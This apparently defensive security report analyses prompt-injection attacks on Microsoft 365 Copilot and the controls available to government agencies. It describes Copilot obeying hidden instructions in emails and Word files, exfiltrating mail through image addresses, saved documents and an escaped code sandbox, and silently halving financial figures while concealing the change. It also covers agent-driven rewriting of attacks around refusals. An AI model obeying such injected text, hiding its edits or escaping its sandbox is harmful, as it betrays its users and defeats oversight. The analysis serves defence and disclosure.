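The ChatMate attack escaped the sandbox where Copilot's Code Interpreter runs programs. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), by Ori Lahav, describes a Word file that led Copilot to run an attacker's program there. The program then took control of the underlying server, which, unlike the sandbox, had an internet connection. The attacker could use that server to send prompts to the victim's Copilot and read its full answers.

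In Rubrik's demonstration, the victim receives what looks like a routine business document, uploads it to Copilot and asks for help filling it in, as a budget officer might do with a supplier's form. The document contains hidden instructions, including one that tells Copilot not to mention the program. Lahav says other kinds of prompt injection, including an email like EchoLeak's, could also have started the attack, but he demonstrated it only with an uploaded file.

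The two-way channel made ChatMate more flexible than EchoLeak, whose attacker had to write all the instructions in advance. With ChatMate, the attacker could ask for the officer's meetings that week, notice one about a contract dispute, and then ask for every email on that contract. Copilot would search with her permissions each time. The exchange could continue until the conversation reached its turn limit, without her doing anything more after uploading the file.

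The data left from Microsoft's server, not through an image in the officer's browser, so the link filter and Content Security Policy that EchoLeak had to get past had nothing to block. Her agency's network logs would not have recorded the connection to the attacker.

Lahav recorded the demonstration after Microsoft had repaired the flaws, so the internet connection to the attacker is simulated. Rubrik says the rest is real. Lahav also reports that he had earlier sent uploaded documents out through the server. The evidence for stealing documents is therefore a little stronger than the evidence for stealing a live conversation, though both would use the same connection. Microsoft's separation between customers held, and Lahav could not reach anyone else's sessions from the server.

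Lahav's account suggests that the attack was hard to develop. He needed five separate faults across Microsoft's cloud products, and at one point he got stuck and put the research aside for about a month. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's announcement of 30 July, Fiehler (2026) calls the attack "relatively easy to do", but may have meant using the finished attack, which would have been much easier than discovering it.

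Rubrik also calls ChatMate the first public example of "remote prompt execution", its name for an attack in which an outsider keeps sending prompts to someone's assistant and adapts them to the answers. It acknowledges that Reprompt had a closely related design, since the attacker's server chose later instructions based on earlier replies. ChatMate's newer feature was that a person could type freely and read full answers through a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside connection.

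Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the one inside the sandbox on 19 March and the one that allowed escape to the server in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 bounty. On 9 June, Microsoft published *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), with a severity score of 8.8. AKS, a cloud service on which customers run their own software, shared the faulty component with Copilot's sandbox.

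The advisory credits Lahav but never mentions Copilot, so an agency searching the CVE list for Copilot flaws would not have found this one. The advisory's instruction that customers must install an update applies to those running AKS. An agency that only used Copilot presumably had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs the sandbox itself.

Rubrik's list of five faults does not include Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in an uploaded file. The repairs closed the way out of the sandbox, but Rubrik reports no change to that tendency, which is the first step of the attack. If someone finds another way out, a similar document might start the attack again.

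Government users may have been exposed briefly. On 2 April, Jones listed Code Interpreter in all three government clouds, about two weeks before Microsoft finished the repair. Rubrik does not say whether the sandboxes in those clouds had the same flaws.

### Instructions that copied themselves through Word

Måløy's attack did not send data anywhere. It made Copilot change a document and then pass the attacker's instructions on to the next one.

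The Hacker News describes the test, in which Måløy put the instructions in a market analysis as small white text on a white background. Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model, so the model received the instructions as ordinary text. Copilot then halved every financial figure in the report it was drafting. It also copied the instructions into the report, again in white, and did not tell the user about either change.

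The user didn't have to attach the hostile file. In one test, Copilot searched OneDrive for material for a quarterly report and found and used the market analysis, which was outside the folder that held the other sources. The attack depended on Work IQ, the system that selects such material, picking the file, so an attacker would need to choose a subject relevant to the target's work. The file also had to be in the user's OneDrive already, for instance because someone had saved an attachment there.

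Måløy then removed the market analysis and attached only the altered first-quarter report to a new request. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and copied the instructions again.

This could happen between two offices of one agency. A contractor sends the programme office a market analysis that contains the hidden text, and an analyst saves it to OneDrive. When she later asks Copilot to draft a report on first-quarter spending, the draft gives the total as $4.2 million instead of $8.4 million. All the other amounts are halved too, so the columns still add up and the percentages are correct. She sees nothing odd and sends the report to the budget office.

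The budget officer attaches that report and the new accounts, which show spending of $9.0 million, and asks Copilot for a second-quarter report. If Copilot halves the amounts from both files, the figures (all invented here) become:

| | True spending | Programme office's report | Budget office's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $8.4 million | $4.2 million | $2.1 million |
| Second quarter | $9.0 million | Not included | $4.5 million |

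Spending rose by about 7 per cent, but the budget office's report shows it more than doubling. Someone could make a bad decision based on the report, and controls that look for sensitive information leaving the agency would find nothing because the agency has lost no data.

The error would also be hard to trace. The budget office never received the contractor's file and used a colleague's report as its source. An investigator who found the white text in that report might suspect the analyst, whose name is on it. To trace the text back to the contractor, the investigator would need a record of which files Copilot had used for the first report. Måløy also describes the missing original as a break in the trail.

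The copying also weakens any defence that treats internal documents as safer than external ones. Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 can inspect the contractor's email when it arrives, but the report that reaches the budget office comes from inside the agency. Aim Labs' idea of a scope violation depends on distinguishing outside instructions from inside data. Here, the outside instructions have become part of an internal document, so a defence would have to track where they came from.

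Måløy calls his work one of the first public demonstrations of a self-propagating "AI worm" in a mainstream office suite, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) says it is the first hidden-text attack he has seen that deliberately copies itself. Unlike a conventional computer worm, which spreads without further help, this one spreads only if somebody uses the altered document in another Copilot drafting or editing task. It would not spread if the budget officer only read the report. The test shows that the chain can work, but not how often Copilot follows such instructions, which an agency would need to know to judge the risk.

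### Microsoft's response to the Word finding

Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026, according to CyberInsider. The later dates come from his timeline, as reported by The Hacker News. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. It first blocked the original wording of the instructions and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The day after the move, Måløy got the whole chain to work on GPT-5.6 with modified instructions. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, and says this type of attack still worked that day. He withheld the full text of the instructions.

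If one wording is blocked, an attacker can find another, and the newer models evidently still followed some versions. Måløy argues that the problem is deeper because a model has to process hostile text to judge it, so "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". This is a good argument against relying on a model to detect the attack, but ordinary software could still remove invisible text before the model receives it. That would have stopped the white text in his test, though an attacker could put visible instructions deep in a long report.

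Microsoft says its classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injection help block high-risk prompts but may not be available in every Copilot scenario. The Hacker News could not determine whether they detect Måløy's instructions. It also found no CVE entry or separate Microsoft advisory for the Word attack. An agency that relied on CVE entries and Microsoft advisories would therefore have received notices about SearchLeak after Microsoft repaired it, but would not have learned of the Word problem, which still existed.

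Microsoft has expressed a view close to Måløy's. In a June post about AI memory, the company wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that deterministic systems should control access to memory. The post was not about Word, but the same reasoning applies to a document whose text can change what the model does.

Måløy has a CVE credit for a separate problem. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), published on 14 July, concerns Copilot in Outlook. In it, Microsoft tells administrators to turn on tags for external senders, which helps its software identify and isolate untrusted mail. The advisory does not mention Word, and agencies should not treat it as a fix for the self-copying instructions.

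For the Word attack, Måløy says customers have no complete fix. He recommends treating outside documents as untrusted, reviewing attached files before using them with Copilot, and checking the finished document before sharing it. Reviewing files on screen would miss white text and any file that Copilot found by itself. Checking the finished document is more useful, but the analyst would have to compare the amounts with the original accounts, because halved amounts would still be consistent with each other.

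## ReLeak, three zero-click attacks disclosed in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that, like EchoLeak, needed only an email and an ordinary question. SearchLeak, ChatMate and the Word attack each needed the victim to click, upload or draft something. Simonovich, who wrote the report, calls the three new attacks ReLeak. The team, formerly Aim Labs, had also found EchoLeak and now works for the network security company Cato Networks.

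Suppose the budget officer asks Copilot to summarise the week's mail, which includes a message from a stranger. Copilot retrieves that message with the others, and the model follows the instructions in it. She doesn't open the message, click a link or approve a permission. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, that Microsoft had changed Copilot's protections since EchoLeak, but that Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task.

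In EchoLeak, the stolen data had to leave through Copilot's answer, but by 2026 Copilot could also save documents and run programs. Antipov writes that these abilities gave data more ways out, and two of the three attacks used them.

### An image request through Bing

The Bing attack most resembled EchoLeak. Copilot put the stolen text in the address of an image, and the officer's browser requested the image automatically. The request went to Bing, whose server contacted the attacker's server and passed the text on. Teams had relayed the stolen text in EchoLeak, and Bing had done so in SearchLeak, though that attack required a click. The ReLeak attack presumably got past the Content Security Policy the same way SearchLeak did, because the policy permitted Bing's hosts.

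Microsoft repaired SearchLeak on 4 June, according to Security.NL's *Microsoft 365 Copilot-lek maakte via één click diefstal e-mails mogelijk*. Cato sent its first ReLeak report 55 days later. Microsoft may have stopped SearchLeak by fixing one of its other weaknesses and left the relay in place. Or it may have closed one Bing function and Cato found another, since Antipov calls the two channels similar but does not say they were identical. Either way, an attacker could still make a permitted host fetch an outside address.

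Varonis had warned about this in June. According to IT-Administrator's *Copilot verriet alles per Linkklick*, Varonis advised security teams to check their lists of permitted hosts for any that an attacker could use as a relay. However, only Microsoft can change Copilot's list.

Antipov does not explain how the image got past Copilot's filter. A filter that removes links to outside sites might have let this image through because its address began with a Microsoft host.

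### A file that nobody opened

In the file attack, Copilot saved a document to OneDrive or SharePoint containing a link with the stolen text in its address. Microsoft's background services processed the new file and requested the link, which sent the text to the attacker's server. Antipov says the attack worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. He describes the files as automatically created, which suggests that the officer did not have to ask for a document.

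In Cato's tests, the request reached the attacker's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* gives the same range and adds that the user had not opened the file. The officer could have read her summary, closed the browser and left her desk before the data went out.

Neither article identifies the background service that made the request. Online storage services commonly process new files to make preview pictures, index their text or look for malware. A document can link to a picture on the web instead of containing it, and software that makes a preview may fetch that picture. If that happened here, the attack used the same mechanism as an image in a Copilot answer, except that a Microsoft server made the request instead of the officer's browser.

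The Content Security Policy could not stop the file attack because the browser applies it only to requests from the Copilot page, and a background service that processes a stored file never loads that page. The attack would therefore have worked even if Microsoft had shortened the list to a single host.

The link filter that Ravia described in 2025 checked the chat answer. To stop the file attack, a similar filter would also have had to check the documents Copilot created, in all four formats. That is more work than checking Markdown, because each format has its own ways of referring to outside material.

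Because of the delay, an officer who noticed an unexpected document within a minute might have deleted it before the service processed it. Few people would react that quickly to a new file in their own folder, though, especially one with a dull name.

### Code that contacted the attacker directly

The third attack used Code Interpreter. The email's instructions led Copilot to run a program that sent the stolen data directly to the attacker's server, without an image or a relay. The browser's policy did not apply because the program ran on Microsoft's servers.

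Microsoft's documentation says that no network traffic can enter or leave this environment, according to Antipov. Cato's researchers broke that isolation. Antipov and Pravda.ru both contrast this result with the documentation, but neither explains how the researchers did it.

An agency that read the documentation before turning on Code Interpreter would have had good reason to think that a program could not send data out. It could have tested this by asking Copilot to run a program that contacted one of the agency's own servers. But the researchers had to get around the isolation first, so the agency's program might well have failed to connect, which would have seemed to confirm the documentation.

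ChatMate had already escaped from this sandbox through a flaw that Microsoft finished repairing in mid-April, about fifteen weeks before Cato's first report. The code attack shows that the sandbox had at least one more way out, but not that the April repair failed, because no source connects the two flaws. Ori Lahav, who found ChatMate, told reporters in Tokyo in November that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as older kinds of containment. He blamed the ChatMate escape on a sandbox that exposed more to attack than it needed to, as HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports.

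An attacker could probably also take more data by some routes than by others. An image address holds a limited amount of text, while a document can contain many links and a program can send a long file in pieces. Antipov gives no figures for how much data Cato extracted by any route.

### What changed after EchoLeak

| | EchoLeak | ReLeak through Bing | ReLeak through a file | ReLeak through code |
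|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions were | In an email | In an email | In an email | In an email |
| What carried the data | An image address in the answer | An image address in the answer | A link in a saved document | A program's own request |
| What contacted the attacker | A Teams or SharePoint server | A Bing server | A Microsoft background service | Copilot's code environment |
| When the data left | While the browser displayed the answer | While the browser displayed the answer | One to eight minutes after the conversation | Presumably while the program ran |
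| Why the Content Security Policy failed | It permitted the relay | It permitted the relay | The browser did not make the request | The browser did not make the request |

The first steps of the attack had changed very little. A stranger could still place text in a mailbox, and Copilot could still retrieve it for an ordinary question and follow its instructions. Microsoft may have improved its classifier, but it did not stop these emails. Their wording is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cato again addressed its instructions to a human reader or found another approach.

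Microsoft had probably closed the relay in Teams. Cato's team knew that relay well and would probably not have looked for another in Bing if it still worked. Microsoft may also have fixed the filter's handling of reference-style images. These repairs blocked the original version of EchoLeak, but the general method of sending data through a permitted Microsoft host still worked.

The file and code attacks are more worrying for an agency than the return of Bing. Microsoft can remove a relay once somebody reports it, and it could in principle check every host on the browser's list for similar functions. Neither step would have stopped the file and code attacks, because Copilot had gained new ways to reach the internet that the safeguards around the chat page did not cover.

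### How Cato found the attacks

Cato's researchers used AI agents to find the ReLeak attacks. According to Antipov, the researchers directed the agents as they wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next tests. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article on a Brazilian forensics site, reports Cato's claim that ReLeak extends EchoLeak and uses this kind of testing to refine new methods of attack.

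Copilot therefore refused at least some of the attempts. Neither Antipov nor Pravda.ru reports how many, or gives a success rate for the finished attacks, the number of test accounts or the model that Copilot used. The delay of one to eight minutes is the only measurement they report. An agency cannot tell from the published figures whether an attack works once in three attempts or once in three hundred, which would be very different risks.

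However, a low success rate would protect an agency less than it used to. An attacker who has to read each refusal and rewrite the email by hand needs days to get past a classifier that blocks most attempts, but an AI agent can do the rewriting automatically. An attacker with a Copilot licence could run these tests on their own account, where nobody at the target would see the failures, and send only the version that worked.

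Cato sells testing and protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI classes the story as credible but not yet confirmed by an independent or official source. Microsoft's repairs support Cato's account, since there would have been little to fix if the attacks had not worked, but they don't show how reliable the attacks were.

### Repair dates and severity

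Cato sent its reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. No source links any fix to a specific attack, so the delays can only be given as ranges. The September fix came 28 to 50 days after the report it answered, and the last fix came 87 to 109 days after its report. Microsoft had all three reports by 20 August, so it knew of two attacks it had not yet fixed for at least 83 days.

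Microsoft probably repaired the ReLeak flaws faster than EchoLeak, which took about four months. Cato again waited for Microsoft to finish, and published 18 days after the last repair. Antipov, Pravda.ru and AIAIAI.FYI do not quote any statement from Microsoft about the attacks.

Antipov is the only source for the CVE numbers, and he links to an outside database for them. He gives CVE-2026-124115 for the Bing attack, CVE-2026-124132 for the file attack and CVE-2026-78501 for the code attack. He could not confirm public severity scores for the Bing and file attacks. The code attack is scored 8.6 out of 10, raised from an initial 7.4.

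He does not explain the change, but an analyst may have first counted the user's question to Copilot as user interaction and then decided not to. Under the CVSS formula, requiring user interaction lowers the score from 8.6 to 7.4 for an attack that works over the network, is easy to carry out, needs no prior access, crosses into another security domain and causes a high loss of confidentiality but no other harm. Other combinations of grades can also produce 7.4, so this is a guess. If it is right, the score rests on the same judgement that Microsoft made for EchoLeak, where it did not count the question either.

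Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. Pravda.ru notes that the tests confirm only that the theft was possible. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft has not said whether it searched its own records.

The file attack may have left better evidence than the others. The document would still be in the victim's OneDrive or SharePoint unless someone deleted it, and its link would contain the attacker's address and the stolen text. An agency could search for documents that Copilot created before 15 November and check for long links to unfamiliar servers. The Bing attack would have left only a visit to Bing in the agency's network log. That log would not have recorded the requests in the file and code attacks, because they came from Microsoft's servers.

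### Whether government users were exposed

Antipov, Pravda.ru and AIAIAI.FYI do not mention GCC, GCC High or DoD. But more of the government could have been exposed than in 2025, because by December 2026 all three environments had Copilot and its Code Interpreter, and the House was using Copilot too.

Each attack would have depended on a different detail of the government version. The Bing attack needed Bing to be on the list of image hosts. The file attack needed Microsoft's background services to be able to contact servers outside the government cloud. The code attack needed a sandbox with the same flaw as the commercial one. Microsoft may have made the government clouds stricter on any of these points, particularly in GCC High and DoD, but it has not published enough for an agency to check. It is also unclear whether the government clouds received the fixes on the same dates as the commercial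 version.

Antipov notes that agents made with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tools for building custom assistants, can also use Code Interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected these agents. Agencies that build their own could ask Microsoft whether it did. GCC and GCC High already have Agent Builder. An agent connected to a case system or a contract database would give a hostile program more to steal than a mailbox alone.

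## What an agency can set for itself, and how one setting failed

An agency can decide who uses Copilot, what Copilot searches on their behalf and which records to keep, but it cannot repair the product or shorten its list of permitted image hosts. Ravia wrote in 2025 that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. In June 2026 Microsoft began offering a rule that keeps outside mail away from Copilot and probably would have prevented it. But the rule is still in preview, and Microsoft has announced it only for the commercial cloud.

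| Control | What it does to an EchoLeak-type attack | Cost to the user | Government clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer licences | Prevents it for people without Copilot | No assistant | All three |
| Narrower file permissions | Reduces what the attacker can take | Occasional requests for access | All three |
| Hiding SharePoint sites from Copilot | Reduces what the attacker can take | Less complete answers | Confirm with Microsoft |
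| Sensitivity labels with DLP rules | Keeps labelled items out of the answer | No help with those items | GCC and DoD by December 2025, GCC High by January 2026 |
| Excluding outside mail | Keeps the hostile email out of the context | No summaries of outside mail | Not announced |
| Web search off | Nothing, if the instructions come by email | No current information from the web | All three |
| Inspecting incoming mail | May stop the email before delivery | Some genuine mail held back | Confirm with Microsoft |
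| Audit logs | Nothing, but they help an investigation | None | Purview covers Copilot, but confirm which records it keeps |

### Fewer users and fewer files

An agency can withhold Copilot licences from some staff. A contracting officer who receives quotations from strangers and also holds rival bids is exposed to attackers and has data they want. The agency might give her Copilot last, even though she may have more use for it than most of her colleagues.

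Most agencies will prefer to keep the licences and reduce what each person can open. Copilot uses the officer's permissions, which are often wider than anyone intended. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* attributes this to outdated sharing settings, public links and excessive group permissions. In an account published by Patient Safety Learning, an NHS worker opened Copilot for the first time and found HR folders, meeting notes and files with patient information. The worker panicked and shut it down. Copilot probably hadn't widened anyone's access, but it had made the files much easier to find.

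Suppose the budget officer can open 20,000 files, 400 of them sensitive, because an old link gives the whole agency access to a personnel site. Administrators remove the link and some outdated group memberships. Suppose also that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing data through her account. These numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files she can open | 20,000 | 2,000 |
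| Sensitive files among them | 400 | 40 |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitive files exposed, multiplied by that chance | 8 | 0.8 |

The expected exposure falls by 90 per cent. But an agency with 100 such officers should still expect two successful attacks a year, because the stranger's email still arrives and Copilot still retrieves it. The chance of success might even rise a little if the clean-up hides some genuine guides to leave or travel, because the attacker's passage would then have less competition in the search. An attack like SearchLeak, in which the attacker chose the searches, could also get closer to the ceiling of 400 files than EchoLeak could.

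Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, told Fortune that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is like playing "Whac-a-Mole", according to People Matters. He recommends detecting misuse and reacting quickly. He is right that no clean-up will be complete, but detection cannot replace it, because an image request can send the data out before anybody sees an alert.

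Correcting permissions on thousands of sites takes time, and Microsoft offers two settings to use in the meantime. One of them, Restricted Content Discovery, hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot and organisation-wide search without changing who may open them. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* recommends it for the sites with the highest risk of oversharing. Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot* reports that a hidden file could still reappear if the user had worked on it recently, until Microsoft began to close this gap in July 2026. On sites with over 500,000 items, the setting can need more than a week to take effect, according to Collab365's *Microsoft adds setting to hide SharePoint sites from Copilot and search*. It does not cover OneDrive, and Microsoft warns in a passage quoted in CIAOPS's *Restrict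 SharePoint content discovery for Copilot* (2025) that overuse leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results".

Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes the other setting, which limits Copilot to a list of approved SharePoint sites. Even then, Microsoft says Copilot can still reach other material, including the user's mail, chats, calendars, OneDrive files and anything colleagues have shared directly with the user. A hostile email would still enter Copilot's context, where its instructions could direct Copilot to the rest of the officer's mailbox.

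### Labels and the rules that act on them

Sensitivity labels can protect mail as well as files if an administrator also writes a DLP rule telling Copilot to exclude items with a given label. Microsoft leaves this exclusion off by default. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that rollouts fail when a file is labeled "Highly Confidential" but no Copilot rule acts on the label.

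When the rule works, Copilot does not process the text of a labelled item, so even a well-written injected instruction cannot extract it. The attack still runs and takes other data. Copilot may still list the labelled item in its citations, so staff should keep secrets out of file names and subject lines.

Microsoft documents several gaps in these rules. The rules cover mail sent since 1 January 2025 but not calendar invitations, and they do not scan files that users upload into a prompt. Changes to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. The rules also limit the officer considerably, because she cannot ask Copilot to summarise a labelled contract or use Copilot's functions in Word when she opens one there.

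No agency could have applied such a rule to its mail while EchoLeak worked. An early version of the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and users could get round it by asking Copilot in Word for the summary that Copilot Chat had refused. According to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), Microsoft began extending the rule to labelled mail in June 2025, the month Aim Labs published its research. Itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) reports that in 2026 Microsoft also began extending it to Office files outside its cloud, including those on a user's own computer.

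Government customers got the label rules later. Microsoft (2025) marked them as launched in GCC and DoD by 12 December 2025, and a separate Microsoft (2025) entry did the same for GCC High by 22 January 2026. Agencies should check that their version covers mail as well as files.

### Keeping outside mail out of the search

The new rule for outside mail compares the domain of the sender's address with the domains that the agency has registered as its own. If the sender's domain matches none of them, Copilot does not summarise, cite or otherwise draw on the message, though the officer can still open it. According to *Learn about using Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention to protect interactions*, Wombatech's copy of Microsoft's documentation, the rule does not inspect the body of the email. An attacker therefore cannot get past it with the kind of careful wording that Aim Labs used to get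 past the classifier.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a harmless message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The test covered only one ordinary email in one organisation's account, but if the rule ignores wording, it should work the same way on a hostile email. The three attacks Simonovich disclosed in December all began with an email, so the rule should have stopped them too if the email came from an outside address.

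The rule has gaps because it checks only the sender. If a colleague forwards the contractor's message, the new sender is inside the agency, and Copilot will probably use the text. It will probably also use mail that an attacker sends from a colleague's hijacked account. The rule also misses a hostile attachment that someone has saved to OneDrive, because the attachment is no longer an email. Måløy's attack on Word used a file in OneDrive.

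The rule can also exclude too much. Office 365 IT Pros found that it treats separate accounts within one multi-tenant organisation as external, so a department whose bureaus run their own tenants could lose Copilot's help with mail between them. The rule also applies to old messages, so an officer may get a different answer to a question she asked the day before. However, Asböck's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* shows that she sees a notice that a policy has restricted the information.

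An agency can limit these drawbacks by applying the rule only to some staff. Office 365 IT Pros suggests executives, selected through an administrative unit, Microsoft's way of grouping accounts. Microsoft's documentation says Copilot policies don't support administrative units. Asböck says administrators can define which internal users the policy includes, so limiting the rule to executives should still work. But an attacker could then write to someone the agency had left out, such as an executive's assistant, who may be able to open many of the same files.

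Microsoft (2026) first planned general availability for July 2026 and listed only the worldwide commercial cloud. It later moved the date to late January 2027 and then, on 6 November, to June 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). An agency in GCC, GCC High or DoD therefore has no announced date for the one setting that would have kept the EchoLeak email out of the context while leaving internal mail searchable.

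As a substitute, such an agency could try having its mail system label all outside mail automatically and using a label rule to exclude that mail from Copilot. It would need to test this carefully, because the label rules were not designed for this purpose and one fault could put every outside message back in the search.

### Web search, mail inspection and logs

An administrator can turn web search off or use a newer DLP rule that blocks a search only when the user's prompt contains sensitive data, such as a passport number. Another rule makes Copilot refuse such a prompt entirely, and Microsoft (2026) was rolling that one out to all three government clouds in July. Both rules check only what the user types. If an officer asks how to apply for leave, neither rule would be triggered, even if Copilot's context contained passport numbers.

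Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 inspects mail on arrival and might stop a hostile email before Copilot can retrieve it. As with Copilot's own classifier, tuning it to catch more of these emails means holding back more genuine mail. The Hacker News found that neither Microsoft nor Måløy had said whether Defender would detect the instructions in his Word attack.

Audit logs help only after a theft. Microsoft says its Purview Audit tool shows administrators Copilot's prompts, its responses and the data it used. If the log lists every passage that Copilot retrieved, an investigator can find each answer that drew on a stranger's email, even where the email contained an instruction not to cite it. This depends on the logs being accurate, and GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* mentions an earlier glitch, criticised in September 2025, that allowed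 false audit logs.

### Service alert CW1226324

In January 2026 the label rules failed. Customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled as confidential, although they had DLP rules to prevent it. The fault was in the chat's Work tab, which draws on the user's own mail and files. It affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued service alert CW1226324 on 3 February and attributed the fault to a "code issue". By 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by 24 February. Office 365 IT Pros asked whether the error had always existed or had come in with a later change. If it had always existed, the rule had never protected those two folders.

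The inbox was unaffected, but Copilot could still have read the text of protected incoming emails in Sent Items, because replies often quote the messages they answer. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the sent mail presumably included whole threads.

Press reports name one public-sector customer, NHS England. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, relays a BBC report that a notice about the fault appeared on NHS England's IT support dashboard. NHS England told the BBC that only the people who wrote the drafts and sent emails could still access them, and that no patient data had been exposed. Fox News reported that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected.

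Microsoft gave much the same answer as NHS England. "This did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see," a spokesperson said, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The spokesperson added that Microsoft's access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". That description is generous, because although the access controls had held and the customers' DLP policies still existed, Copilot was not applying those policies to two folders.

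### Why the reply does not cover injection

Microsoft's reply is a reasonable answer to a privacy complaint. If the budget officer wrote an email herself, a summary of it on her own screen reveals nothing she could not already read. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to "privacy breaches", but no published case shows that the fault let one person see another's mail.

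The reply assumes that only the user receives the answer. In an EchoLeak-type attack, the attacker also receives part of it, by exploiting the officer's own access. Suppose the officer has sent her director a confidential email with the highest price the agency will pay for a contract. A bidder then sends her an email about the same contract, with hostile instructions for Copilot in it. When she asks Copilot where the negotiation stands, the search finds both messages. A working DLP rule would keep the price out of the context. With the fault, the model receives both the price and the instructions, and can leak the price to the bidder, who isn't entitled to see it, by putting it in a web address.

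This would have needed a working injection attack during the same weeks, and nobody has reported one. But the conditions for one probably existed, because Microsoft had not yet fixed the ChatMate flaws, and Lahav believed that an email could have started an attack through them too.

A user's permissions limit what an attacker can take through her account. Label rules are meant to lower that limit for the most sensitive material. For an agency worried about injection, a failed label rule is therefore a security failure even if every user stays within her permissions. The governance architect Harry Mylonas argued more broadly in The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push".

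### What an official can ask and test

An official who approves Copilot can ask Microsoft when the rule for outside mail will reach the agency's cloud, whether the CW1226324 fault affected that cloud, and when the fault began. The official can also ask whether the audit log records every message that Copilot retrieved or only those it cited. Only Microsoft knows the answers, and if it declines to give some of them, the official can record the refusal as an open risk in the approval.

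The agency can test its own settings without Microsoft's help. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, advises customers to check that Copilot enforces their labels and DLP rules. Office 365 IT Pros describes a simple test, run after Microsoft's fix had arrived. The writer sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content.

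An agency could put a message like this in every mail folder, each with a different invented name, and ask Copilot about all of them once a week, since Microsoft can change the service at any time. It should ask both before and after the rule takes effect, as Bertram does, because a message that Copilot could never find can't show whether the rule works. A test that included Sent Items would have found the fault on its first run, while one limited to the inbox would have passed throughout January.

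An agency can test Copilot's resistance to prompt injection by planting harmless emails. A tester writes from an outside address to an account that holds only invented data. The email covers an ordinary office subject and includes an instruction to use an agreed nonsense word in any answer about it. A colleague then asks Copilot a normal question about that subject. If the word appears as instructed, rather than in a description of the email, Copilot has followed a stranger's instruction. If it does not, the tester should check whether Copilot retrieved the email.

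A few failures to inject the word are weak evidence of safety. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, 30 independent attempts will all fail about 4 per cent of the time, so 30 failures cannot comfortably rule out a success rate near 10 per cent. Ruling out a 1 per cent rate takes about 300 failures in a row. At that rate, an attacker who reached 500 recipients would still steal data about five times if each recipient asked one relevant question. The test also covers only the wording the agency tried, and a real attacker would try others.

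Testers can also check how well the audit log supports an investigation. After each planted email, someone who doesn't know which account received it should try to find it using only the log. If they can't, the agency would probably struggle to trace a real theft.

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C supports preparing for attacks that succeed. An official who follows that advice would assume that Copilot may obey some hostile emails, decide which data the agency could bear to lose through one user's account, and set permissions and label rules accordingly. Staff training would not have helped against EchoLeak or the fault in the label rules, although one expert quoted by Underhill calls it the first important action.

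## Which design changes would have stopped EchoLeak

An agency that expects Copilot to obey some hostile emails still depends on Microsoft to limit the damage. Microsoft could have stopped EchoLeak either before the model followed the attacker's instructions or afterwards, when the officer's browser requested an image whose address contained her data. Researchers have tested both approaches on simulated assistants. Defences that try to keep the model from obeying malicious instructions stop most attacks with little inconvenience to users, but determined attackers get past them. Limits on what the assistant can send could have stopped EchoLeak whatever the email said, though they remove some useful features.

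### Marking and filtering outside text

Microsoft described its defences in July 2025, a month after Aim Labs published EchoLeak. One is spotlighting, which alters outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The software may put a random marker before and after the contractor's email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole email, for example in base64, which the model can decode. In each case the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text.

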